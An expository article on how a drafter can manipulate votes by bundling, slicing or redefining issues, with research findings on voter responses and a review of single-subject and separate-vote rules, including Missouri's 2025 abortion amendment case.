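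These opinions were chosen to make the point, so Jones and colleagues also generated coin-flip opinions on 13 issues and tested all 990,784 groupings of the issues into bundles of odd size. Most groupings matched the majority on more than half of the issues. But in almost every set of opinions, at least one grouping gave the drafter more than two-thirds of the issues, and in the most extreme case the drafter won 12 of the 13.

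For a more realistic test, they built committees from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. They used 11 policy questions, including immigration levels, a ban on assault-style weapons, higher taxes on millionaires and a basic income of $12,000 a year. The model can't handle neutral answers, so they dropped everyone who gave one, which left 844 of 8,280 respondents. From these they drew 1,000 committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and 11 others, and looked for the grouping that most favoured the drafter.

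In all 1,000 committees, the drafter could defeat the majority on most of the 11 issues. In most committees the drafter could win seven or eight issues, giving a lowest issue score of −3/11 or −5/11. In one committee the drafter won every issue except free trade agreements. Jones and Christakis (2025), in *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy*, report that this took just three bills. Control over the order of votes seems to be a weaker tool. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, tested it on real-world data for two common procedures and found that a chair typically could not change the outcome that way.

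The committees were probably easier to manipulate than most real groups. To keep the search manageable, Jones and colleagues dropped the four of the survey's 15 suitable questions on which people agreed most, such as background checks for gun buyers. Large majorities are harder to overturn. Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans also kept votes close on issues that divide the parties. People with a definite view on all 11 remaining questions, about a tenth of the sample, may not resemble the rest.

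Jones and colleagues show that a bundle's vote total reveals little about support for its parts and that a hostile drafter could exploit this. They also write that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if legislatures voted on its parts. Their results don't establish this, because the proportion depends on how legislatures actually group issues, which the simulations don't measure.

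The drafter's success is consistent with the finding that a chair can win nothing when voters lean the other way, because the two have different goals. Alon and colleagues' chair has a goal that doesn't depend on the voters' opinions, so when those opinions are coin flips, the majority already agrees with the chair on about half of the issues. Jones and colleagues' drafter takes the minority side of every issue after seeing the opinions, and so starts slightly behind on all of them. In a 31-member committee with coin-flip opinions, the average minority has about 13 members, or 43 per cent. A drafter can overcome a deficit that small on most issues, though never on the whole list in these searches.

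When support is below one half, the chair is bound to fail only if voters lean against the chair by a fixed percentage and there are enough of them that chance exceptions disappear. If each voter is equally likely to support or oppose an issue, the average deficit shrinks towards zero as the committee grows, so even a large committee doesn't meet this condition. Both papers therefore find the greatest scope for manipulation where opinion is nearly even. If opinions were independent and 43 per cent of a very large electorate supported each issue, the drafter would gain nothing by bundling an odd number of issues together.

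### What the drafter needs

To design these bundles, the drafter needs to know both how many people support each issue and which issues the same people support. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their drafter needs complete information, and suggest that the chair of a congressional committee may come close to having it. This is much harder in a mass electorate. The method for p = 1/2 depends on telling an issue with 49.5 per cent support from one with 50 per cent, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Only a chair whose views are generally popular can manage with rough information, because a single bundle of all the issues is enough. Jones and colleagues add that if someone has already collected every voter's opinions, the group should use them to decide each issue by majority.

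They assume equal stakes because voters with unequal stakes would be tempted to trade votes. Without that assumption, the requirement that a quarter of opinions be favourable no longer applies. If a majority cares about one popular measure more than about everything else combined, the drafter can attach ten measures that every voter dislikes, and the package will still pass. Jones and Christakis apply the research to Congress, arguing that someone who cares deeply about tax cuts could end up voting against their own views on immigration and energy. This is plausible, but their simulations can't support it, because every simulated voter cares equally about all 11 issues. A drafter who wants to exploit unequal stakes must also find out how strongly people feel, which is harder than finding out which side they are on.

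Sincere voting is a safer assumption, at least for a single round of votes on items that nobody can change. It becomes doubtful if a rejected package may come back in another form, because a voter who slightly prefers the package to the status quo might reject it in the hope of a better one. Jones and colleagues exclude this brinkmanship, which they associate with fights over the US debt ceiling, by assuming that the bundle already exists and that voters can only accept or reject it.

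Bundling can also fail if voters have the right to divide a package, but a right that only a majority can use may not stop the drafter. In the five-voter town, voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer all three projects to none, and separate votes would leave them with none, so they would vote against dividing the package. The same is true of any bundle that reverses the majority decision on every issue in it, since most voters prefer its result to that of separate votes. To protect the majority decision on each issue, a division rule must therefore apply automatically, as in Kadane's proposal, or let a minority demand division. According to Ballotpedia's *Separate-vote requirement for constitutional amendments*, 32 American state constitutions contain an automatic rule for proposed amendments.

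### How people judge packages

The models also assume that people judge a package by adding up what they like and dislike about its parts. Several experiments are relevant to this assumption, though most measure support for a package rather than how well a drafter designs one.

Rodden and Gallego (2013), in *Issue-bundling*, asked 1,611 Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates without party labels. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the election. In the first, two candidates differed only on economic issues (social spending and taxes on the wealthy). In the second, they differed only on moral issues (abortion and same-sex marriage). The third version bundled the issues, with one candidate on the left on both sets and the other on the right on both. The fourth offered four candidates, one for each combination of positions.

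| Version of the election | Vote for the economic left | Vote for the moral left |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, one kind of issue | 73% | 52% |
| Two candidates, issues bundled | 63% | 63% |
| Four candidates, one for each combination | 74% | 56% |

Bundling lowered support for the economic left by ten percentage points and raised support for the moral left by 11. Most of the economic change came from people with left-leaning economic views and conservative moral views, who made up 19 per cent of the sample. Their support for the economically right-wing candidate rose from 12 per cent when the candidates differed only on economics to 53 per cent when the issues were bundled. It was 9 per cent when they had four candidates to choose from. Among people with the opposite combination of views, who made up 23 per cent of the sample, support for the economic left rose only from 62 to 70 per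 cent.

If voters cared equally about both kinds of issue, both groups would be indifferent between the two bundled candidates. The second group was not, since 70 per cent of it chose the candidate who shared its moral views. The first group split almost evenly, so its members may have been indifferent, or about half may have cared more about one kind of issue and half about the other. In either case, a drafter who only counted the issues on which people agreed with each candidate would have predicted these votes badly. Bundling moved many votes but did not reverse a majority decision, since the left won on both kinds of issue and also won the bundled election. The sample leaned left, which may have made a reversal less likely.

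Voters comparing platforms choose between two packages, but on a ballot item they choose between one package and the status quo. If they feel losses from the status quo more strongly than equal gains, they may reject two bills that would each do more good than harm. In *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion*, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues (2012) propose combining such bills so that the gains from one can offset the losses from the other. An earlier version of the paper describes a laboratory study in which 168 participants judged four hypothetical bills. One bill might cut jobs but protect more forest, while its counterpart added jobs and gave up forest. Participants saw either a single bill or a combined bill that added together the costs and benefits of both. Milkman and colleagues found that combining bills increased support, and that participants valued a combined bill more than the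 sum of its parts.

In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result with policies based on real proposals. They surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021 about four climate policies, such as a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. A control group judged each policy alone, and four other groups judged each policy paired with a second one. The table shows how average support changed on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

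| Policy added to the climate policy | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Upgrading roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant. The pause on regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but it reduced support among liberals by about 0.12 without increasing it among conservatives. The social justice measures reduced support among conservatives without increasing it among liberals. Infrastructure was popular across the political spectrum, but including it did not increase support for the climate policies, as it should have if people were adding up their likes and dislikes.

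Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the parts of a package they dislike, which is known as negativity bias. This need not contradict the laboratory study, because participants there saw the gains and losses already added together, so one bill's gain could hide a loss of jobs in the other. A carbon tax and a pause on regulations can't be added together in this way, so each side can still see the part it objects to. Results also vary with the policies involved. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Bergquist and co-authors in which adding some economically progressive policies to a climate package increased overall support.

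*All or Nothing* (2026) also reports a negativity bias, in a survey experiment on three actual ballot measures from the 2022 American midterm elections. Each measure had several provisions, and the experiment varied how respondents were asked for their support. The bias was strongest for the most complex and least polarised measure.

If voters do give extra weight to what they dislike, a drafter who bundles measures will find unpopular ones harder to pass and popular ones easier to defeat than the equal-stakes models imply. The drafter who won ten of the 11 issues in the committee did so by getting popular proposals rejected, so negativity bias would help a drafter using that method.

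## How much a drafter can change by splitting

A drafter can gain by dividing measures as well as by combining them. Two measures that would each pass alone can fail together, so sometimes the drafter only needs to unbundle them. But a drafter who can also split a single issue into parts, and put those parts in different items, can pass a programme that would fail under every grouping of whole issues. Câmara and Eguia, who call each part a slice, open with an example of this.

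A drafter without a vote wants to pass three policies in a legislature with three voters. Each voter gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the others.

| Voter | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Votes for and against | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0–3 |

No grouping of whole policies passes all three. Each policy fails when voted on separately, and a single bill containing all three fails unanimously. A bill that combines education and gun control passes with the votes of voters 1 and 2, but the tax policy is then voted on alone and fails. The same happens with any other pair.

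The drafter can pass the entire programme by cutting each policy in half and writing three bills, each made of halves of two policies.

| Voter | Education and gun control | Education and taxes | Gun control and taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | |

All three bills pass and leave every voter worse off by 1, though nobody would have voted for them as a single bill.

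### A different majority for each bill

Splitting a policy does not by itself help it pass, since half of the education policy has the same single supporter as the whole and also fails 1 to 2. The halves help because the drafter can use voter 1's support for education twice, to get a vote for gun control and a vote for taxes. Each voter is on the winning side of two bills, gaining a little each time, and on the losing side of the third. Kadane's three dollar transfers had the same structure, but each of those issues was popular to begin with, whereas here the drafter makes three popular bills out of three unpopular policies.

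The damage can be much greater than in this example. If each voter loses 2.9 instead of 2 from the policies they dislike, every bill still passes, because two voters each gain 0.05 from it. The third voter loses 2.9, and after three bills everyone is 2.8 worse off.

Two bills could not have harmed everyone, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and a voter who approves both bills can't lose from the pair. The drafter needs at least three bills so that each voter can be in the minority at least once. A higher threshold for passing a bill raises this number slowly. In a body of 100 members, three bills are still enough in principle if each needs 60 votes, and four are enough if each needs 75. Only a unanimity rule makes it impossible to harm everyone, since then no bill can pass against anyone's wishes.

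### The model behind the example

In Câmara and Eguia's model, the drafter has any number of policies, m, and can divide one unit of each as finely as they like. A bill b contains an amount b(j) of each policy j, between 0 and 1, and the amounts of any one policy across all the bills can't add up to more than 1. If v(i, j) is voter i's gain from the whole of policy j, then the voter's gain from the bill is the sum of b(j) × v(i, j) over all the policies, so a third of a policy brings a third of the gain or loss. The drafter knows everyone's preferences and announces a list of bills. The voters then vote on them in order, and a bill passes if at least q of the n voters approve it.

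The drafter never needs more than m bills, one for each policy, or more than the number of different groups of q voters, plus one. If the same q voters approve two bills, they will also approve the two combined, so the drafter needs at most one bill for each group and one for whatever can't pass. With three voters and majority rule, there are three possible pairs, so four bills are enough even for a programme of 50 policies. A committee of 31 has about 300 million possible groups of 16, so the number of policies is the limit that matters.

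Slicing can also make the drafter's calculations easier. Alon and colleagues proved that finding the best way to sort whole issues can be extremely hard. When policies can be divided, the drafter can take each possible winning group and choose amounts that leave none of its members worse off. Each group gives a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, so the whole calculation is fast if there are few enough groups. A committee of nine, for example, has only 126 groups of five.

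Several of the paper's theorems come from *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), which models a politician who wants a group to approve one proposal of uncertain value and can design a public test of it before the vote. Câmara and Eguia prove that this problem is mathematically identical to the drafter's, with each test result corresponding to a bill. Suppose the proposal has three equally likely outcomes, each giving a different voter a payoff of 3 and the other two voters −2. Without a test, all three voters expect a small loss and would reject the proposal. The politician arranges a test that rules out, at random, one of the two outcomes that would not occur. If it rules out the outcome that favours voter 3, voters 1 and 2 each expect to gain 0.5 and vote yes. Two of the three voters approve after every possible result, so the proposal always passes.

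### When a majority is no better off

Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the bills that pass leave at least half of the voters no better off than under the status quo. This result assumes that the full programme would fail as a single bill, that at least one bill can pass, and that no voter is indifferent between two policies.

The proof is by contradiction. If a majority gained from everything that passed, the drafter could have put all of it into one bill and added a little more of the programme, and that majority would still have approved it. The original list was therefore not the drafter's best. The only exception would be a list that already passed the full programme, but a majority prefers the status quo to the full programme.

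This result doesn't apply to the five-voter town because all three of its projects pass as one bundle. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each gain from that bundle. Whenever a single item passes and nobody is indifferent, a majority must gain from it, but with several items there may be no majority that gains from the combined result.

### Limiting the drafter to one bill

Voters can lose from slicing even if they agree on which policies are good, which are bad and how to rank them. Câmara and Eguia show this with an example where there are two voters and one yes vote is enough to pass a bill. Both voters gain 2 from education. Voter 1 loses 1 from gun control and 6 from taxes, while voter 2 loses 3 and 5. The drafter puts half of education and all of gun control in one bill, which voter 1 accepts, and the other half of education and a fifth of the tax policy in another, which voter 2 accepts. Each voter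 is indifferent to the bill they accept, and the model assumes that indifferent voters say yes.

The first row of the table gives the result. The others show what the same drafter could achieve under different rules.

| Rule | What passes | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of bills, one yes vote enough | Education, gun control, 1/5 of taxes | −0.2 | −2 |
| One bill only, one yes vote enough | Education, gun control, 1/6 of taxes | 0 | −1.83 |
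| Any number of bills, both votes needed | Education, 2/3 of gun control | +1.33 | 0 |
| A separate vote on each whole policy | Education | +2 | +2 |

The one-bill cap helps both voters. Câmara and Eguia prove that it must whenever voters rank the policies and the status quo in the same order. A drafter facing such voters always starts with the policies they like most and works down the list, because replacing a disliked policy with a better-liked one makes a bill easier to pass. Even with one bill, the drafter includes everything the voters like and then adds policies they dislike until one more would make the bill fail. Further bills let the drafter go further down the list, adding only policies that all the voters oppose. Under the same conditions, all voters do at least as well under unanimity as under any weaker voting rule.

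If voters agree on the ranking but disagree about which policies are better than nothing, the cap no longer suits everyone, but a majority still does at least as well with it under simple majority rule. If voters rank the policies differently, the cap can leave some of them much worse off. In the example with three voters, a drafter limited to one bill can pass education, gun control and half of the tax policy with the votes of voters 1 and 2. They break even instead of losing 1, but voter 3 loses 2.5 and would be better off if the drafter could write all three bills.

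Câmara and Eguia see the cap as theoretical support for omnibus bills, though laws limiting each measure to a single subject are meant to encourage the opposite. But their theorem only compares one bill with several bills written by the same drafter. Voters who rank policies alike would do better still with separate votes on whole policies, which pass exactly what everyone wants and give both voters 2 in the example. The cap is useful only if no rule can stop the drafter from combining policies. Jones and colleagues divided the issues at random instead of letting a drafter group them, which explains why they found that more bundles served voters better.

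### Can policies be cut into slices?

Câmara and Eguia's example of a divisible policy is a space programme, which a drafter could split into missions to Mars, Jupiter and the Moon. If the Mars mission matters twice as much as the Moon mission, it counts as a slice twice as large. Spending programmes often have parts like these. A ban on a type of weapon is harder to divide, and so is a bridge, because half a bridge is worth nothing.

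A drafter with a long list of issues may not need to split any of them. Two schools, two gun laws and two tax changes can replace the six halves in the example, provided voters value the two measures of each kind equally. Splitting therefore helps the drafter most when the list is short and the issues on it are large.

The stronger assumption is that every voter values a slice in exact proportion to its size. If voters disagree about the parts, with one caring only about Mars and another only about the Moon, the parts are separate issues, which the drafter can still group as they like. A more serious problem is that a part may be worth little without the rest. If half of the education policy pays for a building and the other half for its teachers, voter 1's gain from the first bill depends on whether the second one passes. Preferences are then no longer separable across bills, and the argument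 that everyone should vote sincerely on each one fails. Câmara and Eguia leave such links between policies to future work. They say that their main insights still hold when there are limits on how finely a drafter can slice, but that the analysis becomes more complicated.

### Would voters see it coming?

The three voters would all do better by rejecting every bill. In the model, they know the full list of bills in advance and understand what outcome it leads to, but they have difficulty keeping an agreement to reject them all.

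The backward reasoning that leads the voters to vote sincerely also gives them a reason to break any promise to vote no. On the last bill, with half of gun control and half of taxes, voters 2 and 3 each gain 0.5 by breaking the promise. Voter 1 can't prevent the resulting loss of 2 by rejecting the earlier bills, and so votes for them to get the gains they offer. A binding agreement would solve the problem. An informal agreement might also work among legislators who expect to deal with each other for years and can punish anyone who breaks it, but a model with a single list of bills leaves out this possibility.

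Real legislators seem to look ahead within a single vote. US senators vote in alphabetical order, and Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that those who vote early are less likely to side with the majority of their party. They explain this with a model in which senators look ahead, so an early voter might break with the party and leave later colleagues to supply the votes. However, foresight did not protect the three voters from a bad outcome.

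It also does not help against a chair who moves a group from policy to policy, picking each proposal after seeing the last result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a chair can always reach their favourite policy, given enough rounds. For this to hold, every other policy must have an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. The chair can create this condition by adding local spending projects or cash transfers to the question, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. Adding other issues can also work, including ones already settled the way the chair wants.

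According to earlier research that Ali and colleagues discuss, an unlimited opportunity to reconsider does restrain the chair, so a chair benefits from a deadline. A drafter who splits policies also needs the results to be final. Once the three bills have passed, every voter would support repealing them all, so the scheme works only if nobody else can put repeal to a vote.

### One school budget or two

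School budgets in Oregon can show whether drafters gain from splitting a request for money. For these budgets, theory predicts the opposite of what the slicing model might suggest, because voters usually want a budget to grow only up to a point.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, if a voter wants to spend 100 and spending will be 40 if the proposal fails, officials can get almost 160 with a single proposal. If they instead ask for an extra 60 in one proposal and a further 60 in another, the voter can approve the first and reject the second. Spending is then 100, a moderate option that the single proposal did not offer.

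Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, used Oregon's school elections from 1980 to 1983 to test two predictions about splitting a budget request. One is that officials who may submit either one proposal or two will submit one. The other is that when voters decide on two budget proposals at the same time, more of them will vote against the second. For example, if the first proposal raises the budget from 40 to 100 and the second raises it from 100 to 160, anyone who wants the second increase also wants the first, but many people want only the first.

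The second prediction is harder to establish than it looks because both votes happen at once. If either proposal can pass without the other, a voter who wants to spend 100 wants the second to pass if the first fails, so their best vote depends on how they expect others to vote. Corcoran and colleagues show that repeatedly ruling out inferior ways of voting is enough to solve the problem.

Oregon abruptly changed the rules for these elections during the period, so we can compare districts' choices under different rules. The comparison is imperfect because a recession in the same years may also have affected how much voters were willing to pay. We also can't tell from vote totals whether the same people supported both proposals.

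These elections bear mainly on the slicing model's assumption that gains are proportional. If the second half of a policy were worth as much to each voter as the first, both halves would have the same supporters and opponents. Greater opposition to a second budget proposal would mean that the drafter can't treat school money as a policy with interchangeable slices. The elections do not test the rest of the mechanism, because a district that asks twice for school money is not combining parts of different policies to win over different groups. Câmara and Eguia note that researchers have studied bundling extensively but know less about slicing.

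Oregon's voters also had a protection that the three legislators lacked, because a district could return with a smaller request after a defeat. In May 1984, voters approved only 15 of 105 school levies. A state education official explained in Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets for the next ballot. If voters did this deliberately, they were rejecting a proposal they might have accepted as a final offer. The figures alone don't show whether they did this or simply opposed higher property taxes.

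A later change to the fallback budget had a clearer effect. Before 1987, a district that lost its levy election often had little or no fallback money. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed it at least as many dollars as it had spent the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. For the voter who wants to spend 100, a guarantee of 90 lowers the largest acceptable budget from nearly 160 to 110.

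## What counts as one issue, and laws that require separate votes

The result of voting issue by issue depends on how the drafter divides the decisions into issues. A school district could ask voters how much to spend on teaching and how much on buildings, or it could ask for the total budget and the share that goes to buildings. Both pairs of questions settle the same two amounts, but majority votes on them can produce different budgets. A rule that requires a separate vote on each issue can't work until someone decides which pair is the right one.

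### The same opinions on different lists

Suppose three voters must decide how many millions to spend on buses and on parks. Each voter has an ideal pair of amounts and likes an outcome less the further it is from that ideal.

| Voter | Buses | Parks | Total | Buses minus parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

When a group votes on a single amount, the median of the voters' ideal amounts beats any other figure. A proposal to spend more fails because the median voter and everyone who wants less will oppose it, and a proposal to spend less fails for the opposite reason. If the town votes on each service separately, it spends 5 on buses and 5 on parks. If it votes on the total and the difference between the two, it chooses a total of 6 and a difference of 0, so it spends 3 on each.

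A direct vote between the two budgets does not settle which list is better. Voters 1 and 2 prefer spending 3 on each service to spending 5 on each, but voters 1 and 3 prefer spending 5 on buses and 3 on parks to spending 3 on each. Every budget loses to some other budget, so neither list can produce a Condorcet winner. If a budget is not on the straight line between the ideals of voters 1 and 2, some other budget is closer to both ideals, and those two voters will prefer it. The same is true of the other two pairs of voters, and no point lies on all three sides of the triangle that the ideals form.

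The drafter also has more than two lists to choose from. If the voters set "buses plus twice parks" and "twice buses minus parks", the medians are 12 and 5, which gives 4.4 for buses and 3.8 for parks. Swapping the two services in these questions gives 3.8 for buses and 4.4 for parks. A legislature can end up voting on similar mixtures when it sets the budgets of two agencies whose responsibilities overlap, though nobody would print such questions on a ballot.

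Yes-or-no issues have the same problem, though there is a better reply to it. Suppose one voter wants only a library, another wants only a sports hall and a third wants both. In separate votes, both buildings pass by 2 to 1. If the ballot instead asks "Should we build the library?" and "Should we make the same decision on both buildings?", the first question passes by 2 to 1 and the second fails by 2 to 1, so the town builds only the library. If the first question is about the sports hall instead, the town builds only the sports hall.

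The reply is that voters' preferences are separable on the first list but not on the others. A voter who wants only the sports hall can answer the question about it without knowing what happens to the library. But the same voter can't say whether the two decisions should match without knowing this, because she wants them to differ if the library fails and to match if it passes. Separability is therefore a reason to treat the library and the sports hall as the real issues.

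That reason does not help with buses and parks. If a voter's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, it equals the squared error on buses plus the squared error on parks. It also equals half the sum of the squared errors on the total and the difference. Preferences are therefore separable on both lists, so neither list is a better candidate for the real issues.

### Choosing questions that lead to a better compromise

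Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, treat this freedom as a way to help voters. They keep simple majority voting and look for the questions that minimize total loss, measured by squared distance. The losses for the three voters are as follows.

| Spending on each service | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (separate votes) | 26 | 26 | 0 | 52 |
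| 3 (total and difference) | 18 | 18 | 8 | 44 |
| 3.67 (average of the ideals) | 18.9 | 18.9 | 3.6 | 41.3 |

The average always gives the smallest total loss, but if a group asked people for their ideal amounts and averaged them, voters would exaggerate. Voter 3 could claim to want 9 on each service, which would raise the average to 5. Exaggerating doesn't help when the group uses the median. Voter 1 already wants more than the median on buses, so claiming to want 60 instead of 6 would not change the median.

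Redefining the questions helps because it can change the medians without changing the average. The average total always equals the sum of the averages for each service, but the median total can differ from the sum of the medians. Here the median total is 6, while the medians sum to 10. A well-meaning drafter can therefore look for the questions whose medians fall closest to the average.

Gershkov and colleagues assume a very large electorate in which each voter's ideal amounts are drawn at random from some distribution. One of their results applies when opinions on two services are independent, so that how much someone wants to spend on buses doesn't help predict how much they want to spend on parks. It also requires that the distribution for each service have a single peak, with its median between the peak and the average, and that the median differ from the average for at least one service.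 Under these conditions, mixing a little of the other service into each question makes voters better off overall than voting on the original services.

Many lopsided distributions meet these conditions. If most people want to spend a modest amount and a few want to spend a great deal, the average is above the median. Adding two independent, lopsided quantities tends to produce a more symmetrical one, whose median is closer to its average. If both distributions are symmetrical, the medians already equal the averages, so there is nothing to gain from combining them.

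The theorem shows that some small change helps, but not that voters should switch to voting on the total and the difference. Gershkov and colleagues give an example in which this switch would do harm. For each service, 40 per cent of voters want to spend nothing, 30 per cent want 0.45 and 30 per cent want 1, and opinions on the two services are independent. Separate votes choose 0.45 for each, very close to the average of 0.435. The median total is 1, so a vote on the total leads to 0.5 for each service, which is further from the average.

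Voting on the total and the difference has a special advantage when opinions on the two services follow the same distribution. For every voter who wants to spend 3 more on buses than on parks, another wants to spend 3 more on parks than on buses. The median and average differences are both zero, so the vote on the difference adds no avoidable loss. Any remaining gap between the median and the average is in the total.

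The 88 per cent bound applies when opinions on the services are independent and follow the same *log-concave* distribution, a family that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions and excludes those with very long tails. In such a distribution, the square of the gap between the median and the average is at most about 28 per cent of the variance. Because voters disagree, even the best compromise leaves a loss of two variances, one for each service. Voting on the total and the difference adds at most 0.28 of a variance. The smallest possible loss is therefore at least 2 ÷ 2.28, or 88 per cent, of the loss from that vote.

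Voters lose at most about 14 per cent more than they would under the perfect compromise. Under the same limit, separate votes guarantee only 78 per cent, because there can be a gap on both services. Both figures are worst cases. If ideal spending follows an exponential distribution, separate votes achieve about 91 per cent, and a vote on the total and the difference achieves about 97 per cent. According to Gershkov and colleagues, majority votes on any list achieve at least 50 per cent, whatever opinions voters hold.

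The independence assumption is the most likely to fail in real budgets, because people who favour a large public sector often want more spending on everything. If everyone who wants more of one service also wants correspondingly more of the other, changing the questions does not help. The results also assume that an error of a million matters equally to voters whichever service it affects. Gershkov and colleagues extend the method to unequal weights, as long as all voters share them, but the guarantee falls towards 50 per cent as one service becomes much more important than the other.

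In 1974 the US Congress made a change of this kind, from voting on spending requests one at a time to voting on the total first. Gershkov and colleagues find that the reform could raise or lower spending, depending on the distribution of opinions, although many people expected it to reduce deficits. Voting on the total first reduces spending from 10 to 6 in the example with three voters, but raises it by about 21 per cent if voters' ideal amounts follow an exponential distribution. They add that an agenda setter could use the same method for selfish ends. A drafter who knew voters' opinions could therefore choose whichever order gave the budget they wanted and defend it as good practice.

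### Legal rules against bundling

Many legal systems limit what a drafter may put in one item. The most common limit in the United States is the *single-subject rule*, under which a bill or ballot measure may deal with only one main subject. Forty-three state constitutions contain some version of it, though in Arkansas and Mississippi it covers only spending bills. Of the 26 states where citizens can put measures on the ballot, 16 apply the rule to all ballot measures. Congress has no such rule for its bills.

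The rule is meant to stop drafters from attaching an unpopular provision to a popular measure, either to get the provision passed or to get the measure defeated. It is also meant to prevent legislators from trading votes by putting their separate projects in one bill, and to make it harder to hide a provision in a long text. This last problem does not arise in models that assume voters know everything about a package.

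The *separate-vote rule* applies to constitutional amendments. If a legislature or a group of citizens proposes more than one amendment at the same election, voters must be able to vote on each one separately. A measure satisfies the single-subject rule if its parts belong to the same topic, but a court applying the separate-vote rule may still find that it is really several amendments.

The Oregon Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Armatta v. Kitzhaber* (1998). Voters had approved a package of rights for crime victims in 1996, with about 59 per cent in favour. The court struck it down because it made two or more substantive changes to the constitution that were not closely related. The court treated the separate-vote rule as the stricter of the two, reasoning that changing a constitution is more serious than changing an ordinary law.

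Legislatures also have division of the question, the rule for splitting a proposal into separate votes that Kadane wanted chairs to apply automatically. In the US House of Representatives, a single member can demand a division if a question contains proposals so distinct that one could stand without the other, and a majority that likes the package can't block the demand. But members can't divide the vote on a bill's final passage, so an omnibus bill still passes or fails as a whole.

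European standards focus on the voter's freedom of choice. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, calls for *unity of content* in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007). The parts of each question must be intrinsically connected, so that voters do not have to accept or reject unrelated provisions as a whole. The code exempts total revisions of a constitution or law, and it counts a revision of several chapters at once as total. This exception is practical, since nobody could put every clause of a new constitution to a separate vote, but it may also let a drafter avoid the standard by making the package bigger.

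Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court derives a similar principle from the constitutional guarantee that citizens can freely form and express their will. In a 2006 judgment, it said that drafters may not join questions in a way that puts voters in a dilemma, without a free choice between the parts. A package is acceptable if its parts have a real connection and the same goal. But the court called unity a relative concept and gave the authorities wide discretion in applying it.

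None of these rules depends on how many people support each part. The library, sports hall and park in the five-voter town could all count as "public amenities", so a single-subject rule might well allow the bundle, which passes even though a majority opposes each project. The rule would be more effective against the drafter who mixed halves of education, gun control and tax policies, because each of those bills obviously covers two subjects. But a drafter who found similar disagreements within one subject could use the same method legally.

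### Broad and narrow subjects

A judge cannot tell from the word "subject" how general to be. A measure on bus fares and cycle lanes has one subject if the judge defines it as transport, and two if the judge counts fares and lanes separately. The rule would forbid nothing if "government" counted as a subject, and would invalidate almost every law if each clause counted as a subject of its own.

Judges can disagree about the right level even when they read the same text. In 2004, Georgia voters approved a constitutional amendment that banned same-sex marriage and also denied recognition to civil unions. A trial judge ruled that voters had a right to vote on civil unions separately. In 2006, the state's supreme court reversed that decision and upheld the amendment.

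Missouri's courts have read the term broadly. The Missouri Court of Appeals set out their tests in *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025). The parts of a measure must relate to a "readily identifiable and reasonably narrow central purpose", and judges must interpret the measure generously when looking for that purpose. Each part must be connected with the general subject, but the parts need not be connected with each other.

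A drafter can therefore put two unrelated provisions in one item if a broad enough heading covers both. The Missouri Court of Appeals cited an earlier case about a measure that limited lobbyists' gifts to legislators and changed how the state draws its legislative districts. The judges in that case accepted both as ways of limiting the influence of partisan and other special interests on the legislature. The appeals court also repeated an earlier observation that "successful single subject challenges are a rarity".

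### Missouri's abortion and gender-transition package

The 2025 case was about an amendment that combined two of the most disputed questions in American politics. In November 2024, Missouri's voters had added a right to reproductive freedom, including abortion, to the state constitution by 51.6 to 48.4 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Right to Reproductive Freedom Amendment (2024)*. The next year, the legislature proposed to repeal that amendment. Each measure appeared on the ballot as Amendment 3.

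The repeal would have banned most abortions, with exceptions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape and incest. It would also have banned gender-transition surgery, hormones and puberty blockers for people under 18, and required anyone challenging a state law on reproductive health care to sue in one particular county. Anna Fitz-James, who brought the case, argued that the last two provisions did not belong in a measure on reproductive health care. The ACLU of Missouri accused the legislature of trying to get a different result by "repackaging the question".

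The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the package. The judges took its central purpose to be reproductive health care, which matched the legislature's title for the measure. They reasoned that gender-transition treatment may affect a person's ability to have children and so may be connected with reproductive health care. They accepted the rule about where to sue because it concerned challenges to laws on the same subject.

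Under this reasoning, the result depends heavily on the chosen heading. If the subject had been abortion, the ban on transition treatment would have been hard to include. The link to fertility could also cover cancer treatment, since chemotherapy can make people infertile. A drafter who writes a measure's title can choose a heading that fits all its parts, and a court that interprets the measure generously is unlikely to object.

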